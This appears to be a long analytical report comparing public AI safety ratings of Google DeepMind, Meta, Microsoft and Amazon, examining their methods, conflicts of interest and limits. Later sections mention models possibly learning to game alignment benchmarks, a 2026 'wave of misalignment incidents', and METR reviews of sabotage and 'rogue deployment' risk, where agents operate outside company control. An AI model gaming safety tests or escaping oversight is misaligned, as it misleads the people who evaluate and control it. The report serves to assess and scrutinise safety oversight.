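The index measures disclosure, so a company with an unsafe model can still score well. For example, one indicator is whether a developer tests its safeguards and publishes the results. A company could get this point by reporting that its safeguards usually fail, while a company with excellent safeguards would not get it without publishing its tests.

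Many of the indicators also have little to do with safety. IBM, for example, got points for disclosing how much water it used in training and that its model cost about $10 million to build. This information is useful to customers, economists and environmental researchers but does not help anyone judge whether a model could assist a terrorist.

Four groups of indicators are much closer to the subject of the other ratings. They cover a model's risks, the safeguards built into it, the company's monitoring after release, and the safeguards for products that use the model. These are the points that the three companies got in 2025:

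| Group | Points available | Google | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Safeguards in products | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 22 | 11 | 14 | 7 |

Amazon did better than Google here, although its overall score was two points lower. OpenAI got 17 of the 22 points, more than any of the three, but its overall score was only 35. The overall score is therefore a poor guide even to how open a company is about safety.

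None of the three got the point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results when it was released. All three had got a point in the White House study for reporting safety tests on earlier models. The two results do not necessarily conflict. The models differ, and the later test includes a deadline, a small change in wording that can turn a pass into a fail when scoring is yes-or-no.

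Yes-or-no scoring also ignores a company's reasons for keeping something secret, so a refusal with an explanation gets the same score as one without. Google acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon made similar acknowledgements for 33. Google sometimes explained why. For example, it declined to say how much computing power it used in training, arguing that competitors and attackers could combine the figure with other details to work out how it builds its models.

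Disclosure still matters for safety because the other ratings depend on it. In response to the index, some companies published how they protect model weights from theft for the first time.

### EleutherAI's critique

The most detailed criticism of the index came from EleutherAI, a research group that builds and releases open models and favors more transparency. Its main argument, in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), was that the first edition mostly measured how well a company had documented a commercial product.

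Researchers usually call a model transparent if they can examine its weights, its training data and how its developers tested it. EleutherAI counted only three of the Foundation Model Transparency Index's 100 points for releasing the weights and data. OpenAI scored 48 for GPT-4 without releasing either. It got half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although EleutherAI thought it had disclosed nothing meaningful about how GPT-4 was made.

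The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, a model built openly by researchers from several institutions and released for anyone to use. It lost points for not reporting how many people it affected and which industries used it, which its makers had no way of knowing. It also lost points for information its makers had published. For instance, the scorers missed that the research paper named the owner of the computers used in training. EleutherAI rescored BLOOM-Z and gave it 85%.

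The critics disclosed an interest in the result, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. An earlier version of their critique also overlooked the point for full access to a model. But anyone can check their examples of missed information against the published papers, so the examples do not depend on the critics' impartiality.

The index's creators replied to some of these points in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes. They said that releasing a model's weights helped a developer on six indicators, but the critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without open weights. The creators also said that a developer could get the privacy points by stating that it did not store or sell users' data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might later suspect them of.

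The critique also predicted that companies would game the index. A company could score 82 by matching what others already disclosed, a figure similar to SaferAI's peer ceiling. Large companies could hire staff to write documents that covered every indicator but told readers little of value, while small research groups could not afford such staff.

Later editions dealt with several of these complaints. Nathan Lambert, one of the four authors of the critique, was among the outside reviewers of the 2025 indicators. The main changes were:

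- The team merged the overlapping indicators on risks, limitations and trustworthiness, which the critics thought gave some topics too much weight.
- Developers who rent computers can now get a point for energy use by explaining that they do not have the figure and naming the company that does.
- The 2025 edition covers only companies, so it no longer applies commercial questions to nonprofit or academic projects.
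- Wan and colleagues report how much scores changed after companies responded, which the critics had wanted to know.

The index also now gives less credit for vague descriptions. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Amazon got 0 out of 4 for basic information about their models, such as size and design, and Meta got 3.

The index still counts every indicator equally, and open weights still directly earn only one point. Google and Amazon therefore scored higher than Meta in 2025, although outside researchers could download and study Llama 4 but not Gemini 2.5 or Nova Premier. Someone who wants to investigate a model independently could reasonably rank Meta above both, while a business that wants to know a supplier's policies might prefer the published order.

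Some evidence supports the critics' prediction about paperwork. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, while the six that did not averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations: companies can reveal new information in their reports, and those willing to write one may be more open anyway. To separate the two, they looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as open weights or a log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group seems to be more open, but this gap is much smaller than the one in the overall scores, so writing a report probably accounts for much of the overall difference.

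## Why the same company gets different grades

The table gives each rating's latest scores for the four companies. A dash means that the raters did not grade the company.

| Rating | Date | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid review | October 2023 | 75% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| White House commitments study | Evidence to December 2024 | 77% (Google) | 67% | 73% | 67% |
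| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 21% | 5% | 3% | — |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 2025 | 41 out of 100 (Google) | 31 | — | 39 |
| SaferAI | December 2025 | 20% | 21% | 18% | 18% |
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | — | — |

In December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still showed the July edition of the AI Safety Index. That edition is the only rating here with results from 2026, and it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, so neither has a current grade.

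Each row's percentages are shares of a different list of practices, so the order of the companies within a row is more informative than the numbers. But the order also changes from row to row. Microsoft came second of the four in the White House study but last of three in AI Lab Watch. Meta is well behind Google DeepMind in most rows but one point ahead of it in SaferAI's.

Most of these differences come from what evidence raters examine, which risks they count, how they score a company's silence, and how they weight the items. Raters also differ in how much a company must do to earn a point, which greatly affects Microsoft's grades.

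### Microsoft's 73% and 3%

Timing does not explain the gap. Microsoft published its safety framework after the White House study stopped collecting evidence and before Stein-Perlman's July 2025 scores, so its later score should have been higher, if anything. Both ratings also relied on public information. Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 on an indicator whenever their search found no adequate document, and Stein-Perlman gave Microsoft almost no credit for tests whose results it had not published.

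Much of the gap arises because Stein-Perlman's test, AI Lab Watch, was much harder for every company. Google fell from 77% in the White House study to 21% in AI Lab Watch, and Meta from 67% to 5%. Microsoft's drop of 70 points was the largest of the three. On security, for example, Microsoft earned two of three points in the White House study for describing how it protects model weights and limits staff access to them. Stein-Perlman asked whether companies were preparing to withstand the world's most capable hackers, and gave Microsoft 0%.

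The choice of risks explains only part of the difference in grades. Nine of the 30 indicators in the White House study cover watermarking, privacy, protecting children and helping with society's greatest challenges, none of which Stein-Perlman scored. Microsoft earned eight of its 22 points on those nine indicators. Without them, Microsoft would have 14 points out of 21, or 67%, and Google would have 15, or 71%.

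Microsoft is just behind Google in the White House study but far behind it in AI Lab Watch. Almost three quarters of Google DeepMind's lead over Microsoft in AI Lab Watch comes from two categories, risk assessment and safety research. Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 56% for its research and Microsoft 15%. The White House study used a yes-or-no indicator for advancing AI safety research, so both companies got the single point available despite that difference.

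Both ratings seem to reflect the same weakness in Microsoft's risk assessment, but they weight it very differently. In the White House study, Microsoft lost one point out of 30 because it had published no results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman put 27% of the total weight on risk assessment and gave Microsoft 1% for it. The White House score is therefore better evidence that Microsoft documents its models and has ordinary corporate safeguards, while the AI Lab Watch score is better evidence of how little it had shown publicly, by mid-2025, about its preparations for a catastrophe.

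### Meta and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues ranked Meta and Google DeepMind differently than AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index did. They attribute this to scoring only what companies commit to in their frameworks. The other two ratings also gave credit for safety research and for what companies report in their model cards. In the frameworks, Meta was more explicit about how its models could lead to harm and about monitoring them after release, while Google DeepMind more often used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

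The AI Safety Index supports this explanation. In the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C for its safety framework and Meta a C-. Judging by the published letters, that is the smallest gap between the two companies in any of the six domains. The largest is in Information Sharing, where Google DeepMind got a B- and Meta a D+. AI Lab Watch shows a similar pattern. Google DeepMind led Meta by 16 points overall, but leaving out risk assessment and safety research and rescaling the other categories would cut its lead to about 8.

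This explains why Google DeepMind loses most of its lead when raters examine only frameworks. It does not show that Meta's framework is better. Meta's lead in SaferAI's rating is only 0.75 points before rounding, and it depends on how SaferAI weights its four dimensions. Without the governance dimension, the two companies tie:

Meta: (23 + 27 + 20) / 3 = 70 / 3 = 23.3%

Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 27) / 3 = 70 / 3 = 23.3%

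Repeating the calculation without each of the other dimensions gives these results:

| Dimension left out | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| Risk identification | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 19.3% | 20.3% |
| Risk treatment | 21.7% | 18.3% |
| Risk governance | 23.3% | 23.3% |

Google DeepMind moves ahead if risk analysis, where Meta scored highest, is excluded from the score. Excluding risk treatment, where Google DeepMind scored highest, increases Meta's lead. These figures include the apparent arithmetic mistake in Meta's marks for risk thresholds. Correcting it would break the tie that occurs when governance is excluded and put Google DeepMind about half a point ahead.

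Governance is a weak basis for ranking Meta first. Meta scored 15% and Google DeepMind 12%, both below the median of 20%, and these scores reflect only what their frameworks mention. The Future of Life Institute's panel, which also considers how companies treat whistleblowers, gave Google DeepMind a C- for governance and Meta a D+.

### The same frameworks, two sets of graders

In 2025, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute each graded the same companies' frameworks twice. Comparing their grades is close to an experiment on how much the choice of grader matters.

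For the safety framework grades in its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave its panel SaferAI's marks as of June 24, along with the quotations behind them, and the panel then chose its own grades. SaferAI gave Meta 26% and Google DeepMind 22%, while the panel gave both companies 1.50, a D+. Hardin (2025) described this slightly differently in the institute's announcement, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, writing that the index included SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks.

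The institute attributes such differences to how reviewers weighted the dimensions. One reviewer emphasised risk treatment and governance, arguing that if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". This emphasis would have helped Google DeepMind, which was slightly ahead on both. But only an extreme weighting could produce a tie on its own. If reviewers had split the weight evenly within each pair of dimensions, they would have had to put about 81% of it on treatment and governance.

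A simpler explanation is that letter grades are too coarse to show a difference of four percentage points. xAI, which scored only 19% with SaferAI, also got 1.50 from the panel. The panel's reviewers also graded each framework by how confident they were that it would prevent catastrophe, whereas SaferAI had scored how fully it met SaferAI's criteria.

The Future of Life Institute kept SaferAI's four headings for its December 2025 edition but left all the scoring to its own panel, which had grown from six members to eight. The institute's staff described each framework in prose, and the panel graded the descriptions. Google DeepMind's score rose to 2.45, a C+. Meta got 1.62, still a D+.

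Google DeepMind had replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September, so its higher grade could reflect a better framework, a change in the grading or both. The other companies help to separate these:

| Company | Framework version | SaferAI, June 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Panel, July 2025 | Panel, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.0, then 3.0 | 22% | 20% | 1.50 | 2.45 |
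| Meta | 1.1 | 26% | 21% | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 36% | 34% | 2.15 | 2.65 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 34% | 33% | 2.00 | 2.55 |
| xAI | Draft, then final | 19% | 16% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The December panel was evidently more generous than the first, though not equally so to every company. Anthropic's panel score rose by 0.50 and OpenAI's by 0.55, although neither company had released a new version of its framework. DeepSeek, which had no published framework in either edition, went from 0 to 0.55. Meta's score rose by 0.12. Its framework had the same version number in both editions, though the December grading sheets date that version to July 14, after the first panel had finished.

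Google DeepMind gained 0.95 points. Its new framework accounts for about 0.4 of that gain if the change in grading helped it as much as it helped Anthropic and OpenAI, or about 0.8 if the change helped it only as much as it helped Meta. The lower figure seems more likely, because the institute groups Google DeepMind's framework with Anthropic's and OpenAI's as the most structured, and whatever made the second panel prefer those two probably applied to Google DeepMind as well. On that estimate, the new framework produced a little under half of the company's gain and about half of the 0.83-point gap that opened between Google DeepMind and Meta. The change in grading produced the rest.

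That estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of companies and because the panel's membership changed at the same time as the information it received. The first panel may have rated Google DeepMind and Meta equally partly because it had seen marks that ranked Meta higher, but this cannot be confirmed from the published scores.

SaferAI's marks suggest a smaller benefit from the revision. Google DeepMind's overall score fell about as much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so the new version made little net difference. SaferAI did credit the improvement that the panel praised, raising Google DeepMind's mark for covering known risks from 25% to 75% after the company added harmful manipulation. But it also deducted marks where the new version replaced firm promises with discretionary ones, which seems to have concerned the panel less.

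Meta's score fell the most in the table's SaferAI columns, from 26% to 21%, though its framework's version number stayed the same. SaferAI's regrading therefore changed Meta's score more than a full revision changed Google DeepMind's.

### How far the ratings are independent

Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in five of the six ratings. The ratings share people, criteria and evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if six teams had worked separately.

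The AI Safety Index borrows the most from other raters. In the December 2025 edition, SaferAI's criteria defined all four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain. For the indicator on technical safety research, the Future of Life Institute used Stein-Perlman's list of companies' publications and added newer papers and companies he had not covered. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, these five indicators would make up about 21% of a company's overall grade. A paper that Stein-Perlman missed could lower a company's score in both his rating and the Index, unless the institute's staff found it.

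Other links between the raters are weaker. Stein-Perlman was also one of the reviewers in 2023. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch's observation that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded cyberattack thresholds that xAI had removed from its draft framework. Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the two teams share members. Nearly all the raters also rely on the same company documents, so a misleading model card could affect several ratings.

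However, the borrowing does not explain Google DeepMind's lead over Meta. Leaving the Safety Frameworks domain out of the December 2025 index would lower Google DeepMind's overall score from 2.08 to 2.01 and Meta's from 1.10 to 1.00, so the gap would hardly change. The raters' shared dependence on published documents is harder to rule out as an explanation. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research and detailed test results, and raters who count these will tend to agree about the company even if they have not read each other's work.

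### What holds across the ratings

Google DeepMind, or Google as a whole, ranked first or tied for first among the four companies in every rating except SaferAI's, where it was within a point of first. None of the four ranked first overall in the latest edition of any rating. Anthropic led four of the ratings, OpenAI led the White House study and IBM led the transparency index.

Microsoft scored at least as well as Amazon in all three ratings that cover both. This is limited evidence that Microsoft's safety practices are better, because all three ratings relied on the companies' own documents and SaferAI gave both companies 18%. No rating that examines conduct more broadly covers Amazon.

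Meta's position relative to Microsoft and Amazon varies by rating. Microsoft scored higher than Meta in the 2023 review and the White House study, but lower in SaferAI's rating and AI Lab Watch. Amazon scored higher than Meta in the 2023 review and the transparency index, the same in the White House study, and lower in SaferAI's rating. Anyone ranking these three companies on safety first has to decide which kind of evidence matters most.

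The raters also disagree about security. SaferAI gave Amazon 74% for its measures to protect models from theft, while Amazon earned one point out of three for security in the White House study. The Future of Life Institute does not grade the protection of model weights.

The raters agree more about how little outsiders can check. The Future of Life Institute's staff found no independent review of any company's own safety evaluations, and SaferAI found no promise to let outside evaluators report freely. None of the three companies in the transparency index earned the point for publishing risk test results at release. These findings rest on three different criteria, two about practices and one about promises, so they depend less on any one rater's choices than the rankings do.

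## How far the ratings measure safety

None of the six ratings measures safety directly. Raters score practices that they expect to reduce risk, and they mostly assume that the practices work. Stelling and colleagues state this assumption when they write that the industry could become substantially safer if a typical company rose to the peer ceiling, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction".

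A company can also be fairly safe for reasons unrelated to its practices. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. By the same logic, a company with poor safeguards and modest models may be less dangerous today than one with good safeguards and very capable models, even though raters would rank the second company higher.

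### Promises and practice

In March 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Three weeks later it published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome", and a longer report seems to have followed in late June. In August, the activist group PauseAI published an open letter, signed by 60 British lawmakers, that accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The lawmakers objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about outside testing, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

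A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson added that the company's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers".

If that is true, Google DeepMind's testing was better than its reporting. Whether it also kept its promise is open to interpretation, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model and Google had called the first release a preview. The lawmakers evidently saw this loophole, because they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable. A company that defines terms like "deployment" or "frontier" for itself can largely choose when its promises apply. OpenAI used a similar loophole that year when it declined to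 publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

Some of the ratings could not reflect the lapse. The White House study had given Google six of the seven points for public reporting, based on evidence that ended about three months before the release. SaferAI rates only frameworks, so the lapse could not change its marks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored Gemini 2.5 itself and gave Google no point for publishing risk tests at release. That indicator covers a specific document on a specific date, so a company cannot earn the point with a general promise or its record on earlier models.

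According to Nolan, Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's and also drew criticism from safety researchers. Stelling and colleagues give a plainer example of a broken promise. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share its test results.

They concede that taking frameworks at face value can give too low a score to a careful company that writes little and too high a score to a careless one that writes well. Even if a company keeps every promise, its score may not reflect how well it does so, because SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. For example, a company could earn marks for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising an outside audit that it then gives to an auditor who lacks the expertise.

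The best defence of the ratings is that companies ought to document these practices in public, so a low score is a fair criticism of a company's framework whatever it does in private. Written promises also give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. The 60 lawmakers could accuse Google DeepMind of a breach only because it had signed a commitment. These are reasons to grade what companies promise, but they give little support for treating SaferAI's scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for Amazon as estimates of how either company behaves.

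### What outsiders cannot see

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence of what a rater misses by working from public documents. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

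Monitoring is one of the four Existential Safety indicators in the AI Safety Index, and Anthropic shares the highest grade in that domain, a D+. The panel gave that grade two months before the risk report came out. But a panel that had read only the public version of the report would probably still have judged the monitoring more favorably than Jurkovic and colleagues did.

That review was fairly light and based on a single document. METR received much more for a second review, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Most safety frameworks depend on such thresholds.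 SaferAI can judge how clearly a company has written a threshold, but someone without access can rarely tell whether a model has crossed it.

Access does not always lower a reviewer's opinion. When METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, it agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report gave inadequate evidence for this. A strict outside grader would have marked down the argument and might have concluded, wrongly in METR's view, that the danger was greater. The Anthropic reviews therefore do not show whether Google DeepMind's or Microsoft's private evidence would raise or lower their grades.

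When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages that the company had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. None of the six ratings involves comparable access. The Future of Life Institute's survey has more questions, but they are the same for every company.

Google and Meta have opened up somewhat further to outside assessment by joining Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot exercise that METR ran in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents working inside a company begin to operate outside its control. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the named participants.

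Evaluators get access by accepting a company's terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes that did not alter their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

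Some critics think an evaluator in this position cannot be independent. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

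The point about authority is hard to answer, since METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. The point about bias looks weaker after METR's October and November reviews, which came out after Gyges wrote. In both, METR disagreed with Anthropic on matters where the company would have preferred its agreement. Scorecard makers, by contrast, need nobody's permission and can grade a company that ignores them, as Stein-Perlman graded Microsoft, but they have to do it from outside the company.

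### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI safety, the subject it grades. According to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card*, the institute recruited public figures in 2025, including Prince Harry and the former Trump aide Steve Bannon, to sign a statement opposing work that could lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Tech Brew he would like "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it.

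One of the ten Information Sharing indicators in the AI Safety Index is whether a company has endorsed that statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. This indicator mainly measures whether a company agrees with the institute about policy. A company could test its models thoroughly or badly whether or not it signed. One could still defend the indicator by arguing that a company's willingness to accept limits affects everyone's safety. Another of the ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

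If reviewers weighted the ten indicators evenly, each would make up only a sixtieth of the overall grade. That is still enough to change a letter for a company just above a grade boundary, as Google DeepMind and Meta both are. Google DeepMind answered the survey and got a B- in this domain, which is worth at least 2.7. Suppose reviewers gave it an A (4.0) for answering. Without that indicator, its domain score would be:

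((10 × 2.7) − 4.0) / 9 = 23 / 9 = 2.56

Its overall score would then fall from 2.01 to about 1.99, and its C would become a C-. The same calculation would turn Meta's D+ into a D. Nobody outside the panel can tell how the reviewers treated the survey, and they may have ignored it or given it less than an A. The indicator for the superintelligence statement would lower the score of any company that answered the survey but did not sign the statement, which would partly cancel the benefit of answering.

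The institute's main safeguard is leaving the grades to the panel, whose members it chose partly for having no conflicts of interest. This is a real protection, though the institute still selects the experts, the indicators and the evidence. Some panellists have also taken public positions on the dangers of AI. David Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known statement on AI risk. However, having a view is different from having a financial interest. It would be hard to find seven people who know the subject well and have no opinion about it, and many of the other obvious experts work for the companies.

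SaferAI has a more specific conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then ranked G42 third of 12 with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in notes to their list of companies and to their results. They also publish their reasons for each mark, so readers can check for favouritism.

G42's lead comes from governance, where it scored 38%, the second-highest mark. On the other three dimensions it averaged 19.7%, while Meta and Google DeepMind both averaged 23.3%. SaferAI may have favoured G42, but the marking could also have been fair. A company advised by the people who wrote the criteria will tend to do well on them, and governance is the dimension a company can most easily improve by writing down roles and committees. Either way, the conflict of interest does little to undermine the four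 companies' scores, because SaferAI marks each framework against fixed criteria. The median would also stay at 18% without G42.

Any bias from the Future of Life Institute's campaign for stricter rules would probably affect the grades more than the ranking. An organisation that wants stricter rules has a reason to mark the whole industry down, but no obvious reason to prefer Google DeepMind to Meta. Academics who were not running such a campaign also placed Google above Meta, in the White House study and the latest transparency index. A reader who distrusts the institute should therefore be more sceptical of its finding that no company deserves better than a C+ than of its ranking.

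### Which risks count

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch graded companies only on their preparations for catastrophe. The AI Safety Index is broader, but half of its grade comes from Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, which all deal mainly with severe risks, and a sixth comes from Current Harms.

The Center for AI Safety critic of AI Lab Watch accepted the focus on extreme risks but thought Stein-Perlman gave too much weight to models escaping human control and too little to misuse. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want more attention to harms already happening. One called the usual definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and the focus on them "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". This reviewer was criticizing how companies test their models, but the criticism also applies to the raters, who award points for the same tests.

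Another reviewer called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees, writing that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm and that many effects are hard to measure or compare across companies. Its examples include psychosis associated with AI, damage to education and the environment, and the concentration of power. It advises readers to treat benchmark results as a minimum estimate of harm, and plans to cover more of these harms in future.

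The new indicator for serious incidents partly fills the gap. Reviewers used it to cite lawsuits in which plaintiffs link deaths and self-harm to the chatbot company Character.ai and to Google, as well as reports of sexual conversations with Meta's companion chatbots. Reviewers would have to allow for the fact that allegations in a lawsuit are weaker evidence than a verdict, and that a company with more users will attract more allegations.

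SaferAI justifies its focus on catastrophe by arguing that some disasters would be irreversible and leave no chance to learn from them. Present harms also have other remedies, such as lawsuits, which are not available for a pandemic that has not happened. Families can sue over a death, and a jury has already returned a verdict against Meta over children's safety.

Catastrophic risk is also the hardest kind to grade. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that advanced AI will resist or escape human control. The subject is still just as important, and a rater could reasonably give it a large weight. But readers should have less confidence in Google DeepMind's D for Existential Safety than in a finding that the company published a document late.

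Google DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains of the latest AI Safety Index, so it would stay ahead however the domains were weighted. Meta's lead over Alibaba Cloud depends more on the weights. Meta got the higher grade in four domains and both companies got an F for Existential Safety, but Alibaba Cloud got a C- for Current Harms and Meta a D-. Going by the published letter grades, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if Current Harms counted for about 40% of the overall grade instead of 17%. Someone who cares mostly about what chatbots do to their users today could reasonably choose such a weight.

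### Writing for the test

A company that knows the criteria can raise its score by changing its documents. EleutherAI predicted this for the transparency index in 2023, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. SaferAI's detailed advice on how to earn more marks is just as useful to companies that do not intend to keep the commitments they publish.

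The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers raised the Safety Frameworks scores of four companies without a safety framework, including DeepSeek and Mistral, because they had signed commitments. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The credit was small, since none of the four got more than a D-. A panellist also warned of "safety-washing", in which a company promotes its product as safer than its rivals' when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

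The same thing can happen to models. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to game these benchmarks. A model might learn to refuse the kinds of requests in a well-known test but still comply when someone words them differently. Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are benchmark results, so a company that trained its models this way would get a better grade without making them safer.

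There is good evidence, however, that companies have not written their safety frameworks to please the graders. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could each roughly double their SaferAI scores by copying one another's best commitments. Google DeepMind instead replaced firm wording with "may" and lost marks. A pledge to pause unilaterally if a model becomes too dangerous takes one sentence to write and earns marks from both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's panel, but the institute reports that Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have weakened or voided theirs.

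Companies have weakened their safety frameworks, which suggests that they didn't regard them purely as public relations. They presumably expect that breaking a firm commitment could hurt them, either because staff and journalists would notice or because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A stricter framework may therefore be a better sign of a company's intentions than accusations of safety-washing suggest.

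### Whether grades predict incidents

If the ratings measure safety well, companies with better grades should have fewer or milder incidents than otherwise similar companies with worse grades. None of the six ratings includes a test of this.

Comparing companies by their grades alone could easily give the wrong idea of how safe they are. Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. On August 14, it disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The failure lasted for most of the year before the panel graded the company, but the institute stopped collecting evidence ten weeks before the disclosure.

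This failure is a reason to doubt the grade, because the panel judged the safeguards without knowing that an important one had been off. But outsiders know about the failure because Anthropic published it in a risk report. A company that had the same problem and kept quiet would have a cleaner record. Counting public incidents could therefore make the most open companies look the most dangerous, and openness helps a company earn a good grade.

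Model capability causes a similar problem. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two highest grades in the index, both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after what Cotra calls a "wave of misalignment incidents" in 2026. They also have some of the most capable models, which companies trust with harder work and which can do more damage when something goes wrong.

A useful study would first record the grades and then count only failures that began after the raters stopped collecting evidence. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a failure and how to score its severity, and the people classifying failures would not know the companies' grades. The researchers would also need to compare companies with similar numbers of users and similarly capable models, or at least adjust for the differences.

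The study should rely on failures that outsiders can find equally well at every company, so that it doesn't penalise openness. One team could try the same attacks on each company's newest model and record how long its safeguards held. Another could compare the date of each release with the date of its safety report, which would have shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro's report came late. Researchers could check each part of a rating against the result it should predict. For instance, SaferAI's marks for safeguards against misuse should predict resistance to attack better than its marks for whistleblowing do.

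The small number of companies would limit any such study. Four companies can be ranked in 24 orders, so a rating unrelated to safety would rank all four correctly by chance about 4% of the time. With the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, the rank correlation between grades and incidents would have to reach about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match, to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a moderately informative rating could still fail. Combining several editions would help less than adding the same number of grades from new companies, because the same companies appear in each edition and their grades change slowly.

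A quicker check would compare the grades with what evaluators find inside the companies. METR's pilot covered four companies that the Future of Life Institute also grades, including Google and Meta. METR could privately rank the four companies' monitoring before seeing the institute's evidence, and that ranking could then be compared with the institute's. Four companies are too few to show much about the ratings in general, but a large disagreement about one company would be worth investigating.

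Neither approach could directly test the grades for catastrophic risk, which SaferAI's rating and AI Lab Watch are mainly meant to provide. Researchers would have to use smaller failures and near misses instead, and assume that companies that avoid those are also the most likely to avoid a catastrophe.

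## Whether being rated has changed what companies do

The people who publish these ratings hope to improve companies' safety practices as well as describe them. The stated aim of the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, was to "incentivize responsible AI development". In theory, public comparison puts pressure on companies because a low grade might embarrass executives, put off researchers the company wants to hire, worry investors or prompt regulators to look more closely.

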